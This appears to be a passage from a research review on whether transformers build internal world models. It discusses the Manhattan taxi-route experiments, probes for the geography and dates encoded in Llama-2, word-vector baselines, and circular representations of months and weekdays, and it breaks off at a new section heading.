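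Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the random-walk model's outputs, using routes it generated between 6,400 random pairs of intersections. Their algorithm kept the intersections in their true places and used real streets wherever a route allowed. When a route contained an illegal turn, the algorithm added a false street in that direction, choosing the end point that let it follow the longest stretch of the remaining route. The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have to pass over existing streets. As a control, they relabelled random turns in correct routes until the same share of routes contained errors. The map from those routes stayed much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model's errors came from an incoherent world model and were not just occasional slips.

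They also forced detours by replacing 75% of the model's turns. Its routes were still valid 74% of the time when the replacements were random legal turns, and 51% of the time when they were the legal turns it ranked lowest. In the second test, the two models trained on shortest paths produced no valid routes.

However, the reconstruction treats every illegal turn as evidence of a false street. A driver with a perfect map who thinks she is on 36th Street when she is on 34th will also try to turn where there is no street, and the algorithm would draw one there. The control doesn't cover this possibility, because relabelling a turn produces an isolated random error, while a lost driver's turns would all be legal from where she thinks she is.

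### Inside the random-walk model

In *World Modeling in Transformers* (preprint, September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the activations of the same random-walk model. For each intersection, they averaged the activations from many visits and subtracted the overall average to get a direction for that intersection. They then read the taxi's position from new activations by finding the closest average. At layer 18, this method was correct at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

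The researchers tested whether the model uses these directions by swapping one intersection's direction for another's. In each test, two intersections, X and T, were both one turn from the goal but required different turns to reach it. When the taxi arrived at X, the researchers subtracted the direction for X from the activation at layer 11 and added the direction for T. The model then chose the turn that leads from T to the goal in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when they added the direction for a random intersection. In a larger set of cases, the edit worked more than half the time for 94.0% of the 4,202 intersections they could test.

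Beckmann and colleagues used two tests of whether the model had learned the streets. In the steering test, they inserted the direction for an intersection, gave the model a turn and checked which intersection's direction grew most in the next activation. The intersection that the street leads to ranked first for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3%. In the probing test, they fitted a linear probe for each of the eight turns to predict the direction for the next intersection from an ordinary activation. At intersections left out of the fitting, 89.2% of the predictions were correct, counting those for turns that the taxi didn't take.

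Probing and steering can give conflicting results. Between training steps 30,000 and 300,000, a smaller model's probing score rose from 72.4% to 82.6%, while its top-five steering score fell from 59.3% to 32.2%. Beckmann and colleagues trust probing more, because steering gives the model an artificial history with only one earlier position. This explanation is plausible, but they offer it as a hypothesis. The causal evidence for streets comes mainly from steering, the test they trust less.

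### Having a map and knowing where you are on it

The model must track its position as well as represent the streets, and it does so mainly by using its own recent position estimates. When Beckmann and colleagues erased position information from the activations at earlier turns, the accuracy of decoding the current intersection fell from 99.8% to 14.8% on routes of 27 to 34 turns. Erasing information about the turns themselves left accuracy at 99.0%. When they kept the last six positions and erased the earlier ones, accuracy was 91.7%.

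An intersection's direction raises the probability of the turns that are legal there, but it does little to favour those that lead to the destination. To head towards the destination, the model relies on what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a plane in the space of activations in which the angle corresponds to the bearing from the current intersection to the goal. They could read the bearing from this plane with a median error of 18.1°. When they set the angle themselves, the taxi travelled in the chosen direction over the next 12 turns, also with a median error of 18.1°. When they removed the plane, the model reached only 23% of destinations 18 to 32 turns away, down from 94%, though more than 99% of its turns were still legal. Removing a random plane made no difference.

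### How a faithful map produces illegal turns

The model has directions for 4,516 intersections in a space of 1,600 dimensions, which has room for at most 1,600 directions at right angles to one another. The directions therefore overlap, an arrangement researchers call superposition. They are also concentrated in part of the space, with 244 dimensions holding 90% of the variation among them. On average, an intersection's direction is 48.1° from the nearest other direction.

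The overlap causes no trouble as long as the signal for the true position is strong. Let s be the strength of that signal and c the cosine similarity between the true intersection's direction and another intersection's direction. The activation is s plus some noise along the true direction, and c × s plus some noise along the other, because the two directions overlap. The wrong intersection has the larger activation when the noise along its direction exceeds the noise along the true direction by more than (1 − c) × s. With s = 500 and c = 0.65, that margin is 175. If s falls to 250, the margin is only 87.5, so half as much noise is enough to put the taxi in the wrong place even though the map hasn't changed. With thousands of other directions, this has many chances to happen.

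Beckmann and colleagues found that the signal weakens when the goal is far away or the route so far is unlikely, and that noise grows with the number of turns taken. Routes in the test used to reconstruct the map covered a median distance of 32 turns, compared with 9 in training. States with at least 60 turns taken and at least 20 remaining made up 0.1% of states on routes like the training data, but 5.4% of states in the test, where they produced 57.4% of the illegal turns.

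Many of the resulting mistakes are harmless. The directions most similar to the true one usually belong to intersections with the same legal turns, so the model can confuse the two, still make a legal turn, and then recover its position from earlier estimates. As the signal weakens further, the model can confuse the true intersection with less similar ones. In 25% of the illegal turns, the strongest direction belonged to a wrong intersection that still overlapped with the true one but typically shared only a third of its legal turns. In 29%, the strongest direction had almost no overlap with the true one. In 24%, the true intersection's direction was still the strongest, but other active directions added enough probability to an illegal turn. Another 16% occurred deep into a route, when a signal for giving up was active and the position was noisy. Most of the rest were unlucky draws in which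 the model had given illegal turns almost no probability.

Editing the activations supports this explanation. Removing the noise from the position code lowered the probability of illegal turns by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure. When the researchers reinforced the true position after every turn, the share of routes without illegal turns rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success on detours from 63.1% to 71.9%, and compression from 0.524 to 0.691. The map therefore works better when the model is more certain of its position. But more than a quarter of detours still failed with this reinforcement, so either the reinforcement was imperfect or the model has other problems as well.

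The compression metric depends heavily on the length of the continuations. When Beckmann and colleagues kept the routes the same and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, they could read the correct shared intersection from the model's activation after either route, even though 94 of the pairs failed the test. The model had represented both routes as reaching the same place, and its errors came later, in the continuations.

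None of this changes the negative findings about the models trained on shortest paths. The first three rows of the table show results from Vafa and colleagues, and the rest show results from Beckmann and colleagues.

| Measure | Shortest paths | Shortest paths with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction (recall) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes with 75% adversarial detours | 0% | 0% | 51% |
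| Intersections decoded at 90% accuracy or better | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Streets, probing test | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Median error when steering the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |

Both the outputs and the activations of the first two models indicate a usable sense of direction but nothing close to a complete street map, so Vafa and colleagues' verdict seems right for those models.

### A graph, a metric map or a list?

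In the random-walk model, the similarity between two intersections' directions depends more on their legal turns than on how close they are on the ground. The intersections fall into 104 groups according to which turns they allow, and 91.4% of them have a direction closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. When Beckmann and colleagues clustered the directions, the clusters matched legal turns with a score of 0.574 and location with a score of 0.192, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Location still has some effect, since among pairs with the same legal turns, the nearest fifth had an average cosine similarity of 0.290 and the farthest fifth 0.213.

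Two corners at opposite ends of Manhattan can therefore have more similar directions than two on the same block, which rules out a metric map in the full space. The model looks more like a graph organised for action. The streets appear in how the direction for one intersection, combined with a turn, leads to the direction for the next, rather than in the similarities between directions.

The grouping is also poor evidence for a map, because it would help a model that only needed to predict legal turns. At step 3,000 of the smaller model's training, 96.4% of directions were already closest to their own group's average, but only 21.8% of intersections were readable with 90% accuracy. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) criticise this kind of grouping in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They fine-tuned models on small data sets that gave each state a random label, then checked how the models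 labelled new sequences. In Othello and in a simple lattice world, the models tended to generalise by which moves were legal rather than by the full state. Beckmann and colleagues reply that the grouping can coexist with a map and makes it more robust. In Manhattan it does coexist with one, since the finished model also distinguishes almost every intersection.

A metric layout may still exist within a smaller part of the space. A linear readout at layer 6 predicted the latitude and longitude of intersections it wasn't fitted on, with an R² of 0.988, where 1 is perfect. An untrained network scored 0.534 and 0.474, presumably because routes through an intersection tend to start nearby and the averages keep some of that information. Beckmann and colleagues say they haven't shown that the model uses this layout.

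The model's compass, which represents the bearing from its position to its goal, gives some reason to think that the model might use coordinates. The training data never state the bearing from one intersection to another, and a graph of unlabelled links would not determine it. The model could calculate the bearing by comparing the coordinates of its position and its goal, which would be a map-like computation, but it could also have learned rough bearings for different areas of the city. Shifting only the coordinate part of the model's representation of its position, and checking whether the compass turns by the right amount, would help to distinguish these two explanations.

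The format may also change from layer to layer. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes small transformers trained on random walks that had to reach a set end point on an open square grid. The task had three versions, with one possible end point, two possible end points, or obstacles in the way. Just after the first attention step, the activations contained the walker's coordinates and the elapsed time in nearly the same form in all three. Later processing turned this into a code for the next step that differed between versions. The Manhattan results fit this pattern, with coordinates readable at layer 6 and the grouping by legal turns measured at layer 18. But the Manhattan task is different because the model has to learn where each of its thousands of starting points lies, whereas position on an open grid is just the sum of the moves.

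### Does the model exploit the correspondence?

Beckmann and colleagues suggest that the model meets two philosophical conditions for representing the world. They cite the intersections and streets as evidence that the model's structure corresponds to the world's, and the relocation edit as evidence that the model exploits this correspondence. The correspondence is well supported for the graph of streets. The relocation edit is weaker evidence of exploitation than they suggest, because it changes only one item and Williams's condition concerns relations. A model that stored separate entries such as "from T, north leads to the goal" would pass the same test.

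The other results make a better case. The model estimates its position from earlier positions and loses track when it can't access them. In the steering test, an intersection plus a turn usually activates the intersection at the other end of the street, so the steps from one activation to the next follow the streets. Nobody has yet changed a street inside the network. If researchers made north from A lead to C instead of B, and the model then planned its routes accordingly, they would have direct evidence that it uses the relation between intersections.

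Even this wouldn't show whether the model stores its streets as a connected layout or one by one. The probing test hints at a connected layout, because the probes worked at intersections outside their training data. If each intersection had an arbitrary code and each street a separate entry, the probes would have had no pattern to extend. However, the model might have looked up the neighbouring intersections by layer 15, where the researchers applied the probes, so the probes may only have read off the result.

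### Other evidence on the Manhattan routes

A model can make a wrong turn because it is missing a street, has mistaken its position or has a faulty sense of direction, and any of these could happen whether it stores the city as a metric map, a graph or a list. Wrong turns are therefore weak evidence about which format it uses, and correct turns don't settle the question either. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that a program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a lookup table of move sequences, without anything they would call a model of the game.

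In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) independently trained narrower models on the same random walks, with six passes through the data instead of one. With ordinary training, 97.0% of routes between new pairs of intersections were valid, and 85% were valid with random detours. A version that also learned to predict its own next activation reached 98.7% and 95%, and its reconstructed map had few false streets, most of them local. Training on lists of turns therefore doesn't have to produce a tangled map.

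Beckmann and colleagues also examined the internals of these narrower models and could read intersections from them about as well as from the large model. The narrower models lost their position less often, at 0.56% of steps with ordinary training and 0.24% with the added objective, compared with 1.52% for the large model. Longer training may account for part of the difference. These comparisons support the distinction between having a map and locating oneself on it, but they come from the same team and use the same methods as the original analysis. The team has released its code, so other researchers can repeat the relocation and compass experiments, which have so far been reported only in a single preprint.

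## Places and dates read from the names of cities and people

The Manhattan model learned its streets from records of movement along them. A model trained on ordinary text has less direct evidence of geography. The name Los Angeles appears mostly in sentences about things like films, traffic and baseball, and only occasionally in ones that say where the city is. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) investigated whether the activation at a place's name still contains its latitude and longitude, and whether the activation at a person's name contains a date.

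They assembled six data sets of names, three for places and three for dates. They ran each name through Llama-2, a family of language models with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters, or weights, and saved the activation at the name's last token in every layer. For n names and activations of d numbers, this gives a table A with n rows and d columns. A second table, Y, holds the true coordinates or dates. The probe is a table of weights, W, that minimises

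‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖², which gives W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY.

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. This method is called ridge regression. The penalty is necessary because d is between 4,096 and 8,192, so a probe without it could fit many chance patterns in the training names.

Gurnee and Tegmark scored the probes on names not used to fit them, using R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)², where y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average true value. Always guessing the average scores 0. The table shows the results at 60% of each model's depth.

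| Names and what the probe predicts | Number of names | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide, coordinates | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States, coordinates | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City, coordinates | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures, year of death | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books, release date | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
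| News headlines, publication date | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network improved R² by 0.02 at most. Asking for the latitude and longitude before giving the name made almost no difference, which suggests that the model retrieves a place's location on reading its name, whether or not the location is needed. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy by more than Gurnee and Tegmark expected.

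A headline's date can be read from its wording, without any timeline. For example, anyone who knows when people began to write "socially distanced" can date the headline "Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj" to within a year or two. The words that usually surround a place's name may similarly indicate its location.

### What word statistics already contain

Psychologists recovered maps from word statistics long before large language models existed. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) used newspaper text to measure the similarity of the contexts in which the names of the 50 largest US cities appeared. They then placed cities with similar contexts close together, and the resulting positions correlated with the cities' true longitudes and latitudes. As Gatti et al. (2022) point out in *Spatial representations without spatial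 computations*, the arrangement was only relative, and nothing in it distinguished north from south or east from west. It still counts as a map, just as a street plan without a compass arrow does. There is also a proof that co-occurrence statistics can produce coordinates.

*Reconstructing Maps from Text* notes that the older methods could rebuild a map only when the city names occurred together in the text. Another model in the same work, which stores individual instances, did not need the names to occur together.

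Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) began the comparison with language models in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*. They found only limited geographic information in the models of the time, though the larger ones did best. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute the weak result to the models' small size, since the largest had 345 million parameters. Gurnee and Tegmark did not test static word embeddings on their own, much larger data sets.

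In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) used two of the six data sets, the places worldwide and the historical figures. He represented each name by the average of its words' static vectors and kept the same kind of probe and the same split into training and test names. R² was between 0.50 and 0.59 for coordinates and between 0.42 and 0.57 for year of death, depending on which vectors he used.

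Averaged word vectors can't distinguish between two places with the same name, so Barenholtz also tried Wikipedia2Vec. It gives every Wikipedia article its own static vector, based on the words around links to the article and on the articles linked with it. The next table compares the two kinds of vectors on the 5,984 test places that have a Wikipedia2Vec vector.

| Source of the vectors | R² (latitude / longitude) | Correlation within countries (latitude / longitude) | Median error (km) |
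|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the name's words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of the name's words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per place | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 |
| Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 |

For year of death, the vectors for identified people reached 0.80, against 0.82 for Llama-2-7B, a difference too small to be reliable. Barenholtz acknowledges that these vectors have two advantages. Each name has already been matched to a particular place or person, which a language model must do for itself, and the vectors were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the place names. He presents them as proof that fixed associations can account for most of the performance, not as a fair comparison with a language model.

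Barenholtz found some of those associations by looking for words whose vectors were closest to the names of places further east or west. British spellings such as "organising" and "centred" were closest to the names of eastern places, and "ucla" and "purdue" to those of western ones. None of these words gives a location, but single words correlated with a coordinate at up to 0.45.

R² alone understates how much the language models add. Pythia and the static vectors for identified places have nearly the same R², but Pythia's median error is 1,192 km, compared with 2,448 km for the static vectors. Llama-2's median error is smaller still, at less than a third of the static vectors'. R² is based on squared errors, so a few names placed on the wrong continent can offset many accurate predictions. Pythia seems to place most names fairly well and some very badly, while the static vectors place nearly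 all of them only roughly.

### Why the country is almost enough

R² is also a very poor measure of whether a probe puts the places in a country in the right order. Lille and Marseille, at opposite ends of France, differ by about 7 degrees of latitude, and Marseille and Sydney by about 77. Because errors are squared, confusing Marseille with Sydney lowers R² more than a hundred times as much as confusing it with Lille. Differences between countries account for 96% of the variance in latitude and 97% of the variance in longitude.

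Barenholtz built a predictor that receives only the name of the country and always answers with the average position of that country's places in the training data, so it puts Lille and Marseille on the same spot. Its errors come from variation within countries, which is about 4% of the total variation for latitude and 3% for longitude, so its R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. These scores are higher than those of any language model in either study, even though the predictor's correlation within countries is exactly zero.

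Gurnee and Tegmark had raised the same worry. An activation might contain no coordinates, only a separate direction for "is in France", another for "is in Japan" and so on. A linear probe could multiply each direction by the latitude of its country and add up the results. The resulting map would look excellent even though the model encoded only which country each place is in and the geography came from the probe. This is close to the problem with Othello, where the researchers supplied the eight-by-eight grid. It also matters for whether the model's format is map-like, because entries like "Lyon is in France" are what one would expect from a sentence-like store.

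On the names Barenholtz used for this analysis, Llama-2-7B's predictions correlated only modestly with the truth within countries, at 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When he replaced each prediction with the model's average prediction for the correct country, R² for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93, because the scatter of the predictions within countries added more error than their correlation with the truth removed.

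However, the low correlations are partly due to the probe. Barenholtz removed from the activations everything linearly predictable from the country, which reduced R² to 0.01 or less, and fitted a new probe to the remainder. This probe ordered places within countries much better than the original, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. The original probe had to locate the countries correctly first, and presumably the weights it used for this also misplaced places within a country when their names suggested a different one.

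Some of the order inside countries comes from the names themselves. In about a quarter of the worldwide names, the original title ended in a state or province, which Gurnee and Tegmark moved to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". A probe can easily use "Iowa" to place the county. But averaged word vectors also contain "Iowa", and when Barenholtz also removed what static vectors could predict beyond the country, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. Most of the order inside countries is therefore present in Llama-2 but not in simple word averages. This result does not show whether the better vectors for identified places would account for more of it.

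The probes that Gurnee and Tegmark fitted on American places alone also suggest that the activations encode more than a place's country. Their R² of 0.80 for the 7B model and 0.86 for the 70B model would be impossible if the activations encoded only that a place is in the United States. However, the probes could be relying on which state a place is in. A control for this would be a predictor that receives only the state, but Barenholtz did not analyse the American places. Probes recover little about locations within New York City, at least from Llama-2, which is several generations old. Larger models were trained on more text about individual streets and may do better.

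Historical figures give much weaker evidence of a layout. Their years of death span nearly 2,800 years, and the century accounts for 99.6% of the variance. Within centuries, no vectors ordered people with a correlation above 0.14. Removing the century and refitting the probe left Llama-2 at 0.13, although this approach helped a lot with places. Also removing what static vectors could predict lowered the correlation to 0.03. A linear probe on Llama-2 places people in roughly the right era, with a median error of 95 years, but it seems to get little more than that from their names.

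### Leaving out countries, continents and centuries

If the probe only adds up memberships, it should do no better than chance on a country absent from its training data. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving out one country at a time. For each place, they measured the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own predicted position was. This share would be 0.5 by chance. For the 70B model, it rose from 0.071 with the country included to 0.164 with the country left out. The probe typically put the missing country in the right direction from the centre of the data but at the wrong distance.

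That is better than a list of countries alone would allow. Gurnee and Tegmark call it weak evidence for real coordinates and note that a hierarchy of memberships would also produce it. If France is left out, the data still include Belgium, Spain and Switzerland. France shares a language with Belgium, a coastline with Spain, and mountain ranges with Spain and Switzerland. Directions for "French-speaking" and "Mediterranean" would place a French town in about the right location.

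Barenholtz left out each of five continents in turn, so that the probe was tested on places whose neighbours were also missing from its training data. Every set of vectors did worse than guessing the average. Llama-2-7B scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with 0.89 for both when he left out places at random. Its median error in longitude for the Americas was 152.5 degrees. Longitude is difficult because it runs in a circle, and a flat probe fitted without the Americas cannot learn where the two ends meet. Latitude doesn't have this problem, but the median error for Europe was still 34.4 degrees.

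The result is evidence against calling the probe's direction the model's own axis of latitude. If the model had an axis that ran evenly through the whole world, a probe fitted on four continents should have had a fair chance of finding it and extending to the fifth. The result is weaker evidence against the model having a geographic layout at all. In a space with thousands of dimensions, many directions fit four continents equally well, and ridge regression picks the one with small weights, which may not be the one that extends to the fifth.

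The results for dates are similar. When Gurnee and Tegmark left out a century of historical figures, the 70B model's error barely changed, from 0.115 to 0.119, because the centuries on either side were still in the data. Barenholtz left out a fifth of the figures at a time, in order of date. Llama-2 had an R² of 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while all the static vectors he tested scored below zero. Llama-2's median error was 97 to 133 years for the three middle periods but 509 for the earliest and 337 for the latest, where the probe had to extrapolate.

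In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in commercial models that turn a text into a single vector. Instead of fitting a probe, they took a few pairs of texts from opposite ends of a scale, added up the differences between the vectors in each pair to get an axis, and ranked everything else along it. Two pairs of places were enough to rank landmarks by longitude with a Kendall correlation of 0.795, and by latitude with 0.615, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. An axis built from so few pairs can't have memorised the positions of countries. But on daily news from 2020 to 2025, the time axis reliably ordered only the days between its end points. They conclude that it follows the drift of topics over a period and is not a general axis of time.

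All of this fits Gurnee and Tegmark's conjecture that the model has a mesh of reference points at several scales, such as continents, countries and regions, and represents each place as a combination of the nearest ones. Such a mesh would represent places between its points well and places beyond them badly. It would also make the distinction between memberships and coordinates less sharp, since a place that belongs to enough overlapping regions in the right proportions has a position. Whether the mesh counts as a map would then depend on whether its reference points are arranged correctly relative to one another. A probe can't show this if it is given their coordinates during fitting.

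Comparing distances directly avoids the problem, because the researcher uses no coordinates until the final comparison. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) did this in *More than Correlation* with two models of less than 2 billion parameters, GPT-Neo and DeBERTa-v2. For each of 100 countries, they ranked the others by distance on the ground and by distance between activations. The two rankings agreed only slightly, with average Kendall correlations of 0.20 to 0.21. Much of the distance between countries in the full activation space evidently has nothing to do with geography.

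### Does the model use the coordinates?

Even a well-controlled, accurate probe does not show whether the model uses the information the probe reads. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. They found some whose activity tracked the latitude, longitude or date of the things named in the data, although nobody had trained them to do so. The activity of one neuron in Llama-2-7B had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Gurnee and Tegmark gave the model the title and creator of a work, followed by "was written in 19", and held this neuron's activity at a series of fixed values. The predicted decade changed for all three works they show, a song, a film and a book.

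They also switched off neurons one at a time and looked for the Wikipedia passages where predictions worsened most. Without one space neuron, the model became much worse at predicting "Europe" after a phrase such as "one of the oldest cities in". Without another, most of the largest losses were in letter codes for types of climate. Switching off one time neuron mainly damaged predictions of album titles, most of them from the early 1990s. The neurons clearly affect the output, but continents, climates and albums from one decade are coarse groups that word associations also provide. These effects are therefore not evidence that the neurons encode coordinates rather than groups.

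In an early test of the coordinates themselves, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-Neo a city and its district followed by "is located in the country of", and took the twelfth-layer activation at the end of the city's name. They changed this activation in 80 small steps to move a probe's reading either towards the city's true coordinates or away from them. Moving the reading away lowered the share of correct countries by about 50 percentage points, to almost zero, while moving it closer raised the share by 0.18 percentage points.

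Chen and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the model already performing near its best, which may be true. But the larger effect, the drop caused by pushing activations away from the true coordinates, is less informative. Such a push isn't toward any particular location, so the drop may only be the damage that any sufficiently abnormal activation causes.

In a more specific experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. They then changed Tokyo's activation in an earlier layer until the probe gave the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell. Random changes to activations had no effect on the classifier's accuracy. It is encouraging that scores for neighboring countries also moved in the right direction, but the shifts were too small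 to change the classifier's answer from Japan.

Even if the experiment had fully succeeded, the result would have been ambiguous, because the question was about countries. A push towards Buenos Aires could work by strengthening "is in South America" and weakening "is in East Asia". To distinguish coordinates from membership in a region, the experiment would have to shift a city's represented position within its own country and ask about something that depends on position, such as whether the city lies north of another.

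### Real places or patterns in text

Even if the activations have a layout that matches the globe, that layout might not represent the globe. Williams introduces this problem with a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands. The octopus hears only the signals two English speakers send each other, and it learns their patterns so well that it can eventually take the place of one of them. Bender and Koller's intuition is that it still has no idea what a coconut is, because nothing connects the signals to coconuts. A language model trained only on text seems to be in the same position with Paris.

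Accounts based on structural correspondence allow a model to represent places without direct contact with the world, since its internal layout can still match the world. But Williams worries that such a layout may help the model only because it matches how people write about places. Barenholtz's static vectors make this possibility measurable, because they record only how words are distributed, and a fairly good map of the world can be read from them.

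Williams requires that the model use the relations between states, and he cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on capital cities as an example of the right sort of evidence. They found a vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and "China" into "Beijing" when the model added it in a certain layer. The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, but where it worked, the model's answer depended on an offset between two points and not only on the points themselves. Chen and colleagues' results include nothing equivalent, since each edit concerned one city at a time.

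This is also the geography experiment that Williams criticized for counting true answers as successes, although GPT-Neo and DeBERTa-v2 had learned only to predict missing or following words. That problem seems minor, because a city's true country is nearly always the probable answer too. His other criticism is serious, because Chen and colleagues tested only the correspondence with real geography. The effect of moving activations towards the facts means little without a comparison to the effect of moving them towards the word statistics.

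Training on text alone does not settle which correspondence a model relies on. Williams imagines a model continuing a passage by someone with a poor grasp of geography. The model might start from an accurate layout and then adjust its answer away from the truth, because the writer would probably make a mistake. It would then be using real geography to predict text. Williams sees an additional reason to expect structures whose function is to match the world when later training has rewarded a model for true answers.

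Static vectors make his proposed comparison practical because they often put places in the wrong spot. Cayenne, for example, is the capital of French Guiana, on the north coast of South America, but people write about it with many of the words they use for France. A probe on static vectors would probably place it too close to Europe. Researchers could shift the model's activation for Cayenne towards its true coordinates in one run and, by the same amount, towards the position decoded from static vectors in another. They could then compare how well the model predicts real passages about the city's climate, neighbours and flight times. If the true coordinates helped more across many such places, the match with the world would be contributing something to the model's predictions that word associations could not.

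## Months, years and counts arranged on circles and curves

Several language models arrange months and weekdays in a circle, where each month can lie between its two neighbours. A straight axis, like the south-to-north one that the probes for latitude looked for, would put December as far as possible from January. At least one model places the number of characters in a line of text along a twisting curve.

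Circular and curved arrangements of months, years and counts are the clearest candidates in language models for an analog format, in which the representation of a quantity varies in step with the quantity. In a mercury thermometer, a height between two marks means a temperature between them, and the distance between two heights gives the difference in temperature. Names such as "Monday" and "Tuesday" don't work this way, so finding the day two days after Monday requires a list of which day follows which. A model that represented the day as an angle could add two days by rotating it two-sevenths of a circle, without using such a list. But a circular arrangement alone doesn't show that the model calculates by rotation, or that the points between Monday and Tuesday mean anything.

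### Weekdays and months on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circular arrangements of weekdays and months without deciding in advance which concepts to look for. They used sparse autoencoders to split activations into features, grouped features that point in similar directions, and examined the shape each group forms. In the small model GPT-2, the weekdays lie in order around a circle in one group, and the months lie in order around a circle in another. They also found both circles in Mistral 7B, a larger model.

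A circle occupies two dimensions, so it might be just two separate one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues count a feature as truly multi-dimensional if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. The two coordinates of a point on a circle do not vary independently, because a point at the far right must be halfway up.

They then gave three models sums such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

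| Model | Weekday sums correct (of 49) | Month sums correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |

Random guessing among the days or months would get about 7 and 12 right, so GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the sums.

To test whether the two larger models use their circles, Engels and colleagues changed the activation at the name of the starting day or month. They moved its position on the circle to the point for a different day or month and set everything else in the activation to its average over all the prompts. For example, the correct answer to "five months after November" is April, and moving November's point to January's should push the model towards June. In the early layers, these changes affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day or month, especially for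 weekdays, which shows that the circle alone carries enough information to change the answer. When they tried points inside and outside Mistral's weekday circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

These edits take place before the model combines the month with the number, so they show that it reads the starting month from the circle, but not that it reaches the answer by moving around the circle.

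### How the model does the sum

Llama-3.1-8B apparently doesn't add a number of months to a starting month by turning the month circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, looked for the layer where the model combines the month and the number. Just before the last part of layer 18, they could replace either one separately at the final token, and the answer changed correctly in more than 95% of cases. Just after that part, replacing the month mostly stopped working, but they could replace the answer instead. If the model turned the month circle to get the answer, the circle should be present where the two are combined. Probes found the circle at the name of the starting month, but at the final token they couldn't reliably find one for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

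The model answered questions about months by first computing an ordinary sum. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activations from "6+8=" into a month question, the model tended to answer "February", which is month 14 if counting wraps around at 12. Copying from "six months after August" into an addition prompt produced 14, or sometimes 114. Counting answers with an extra hundred as correct, the method gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, and it never made a month more likely. Month questions with the sums 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although both mean March, so the model hadn't yet wrapped the sum around the year. On this account, the model answers "five months after November" by computing 5 + 11 = 16 and only later converting 16 to April.

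The addition does use circles, but they represent numbers rather than the calendar. The model represents the sum as angles on several circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Numbers with the same last digit, such as 14 and 24, share a position on the period-10 circle, and all even numbers share one on the period-2 circle. A group of 28 neurons in layer 18 performs most of this computation. Switching them off lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Feucht and colleagues also fitted probes for the number circles on addition problems and used them to change the model's answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. They had to amplify the signal to ten times its normal strength, which suggests that the model also relies on other information.

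The model mixes map-like and sentence-like formats. Each number circle holds a quantity as an angle, but together the circles work more like the dials on a meter than like a calendar. The starting month and the number of months to add are stored in parts that can be replaced separately, as a sentence-like format requires. The experiments don't establish full role-filler independence, though, because they don't show that the same internal "six" serves both as a month and as a number of months to add. Feucht and colleagues tested only forward addition in one model. A model might use the month circle more directly to work out how far apart July and September are.

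### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

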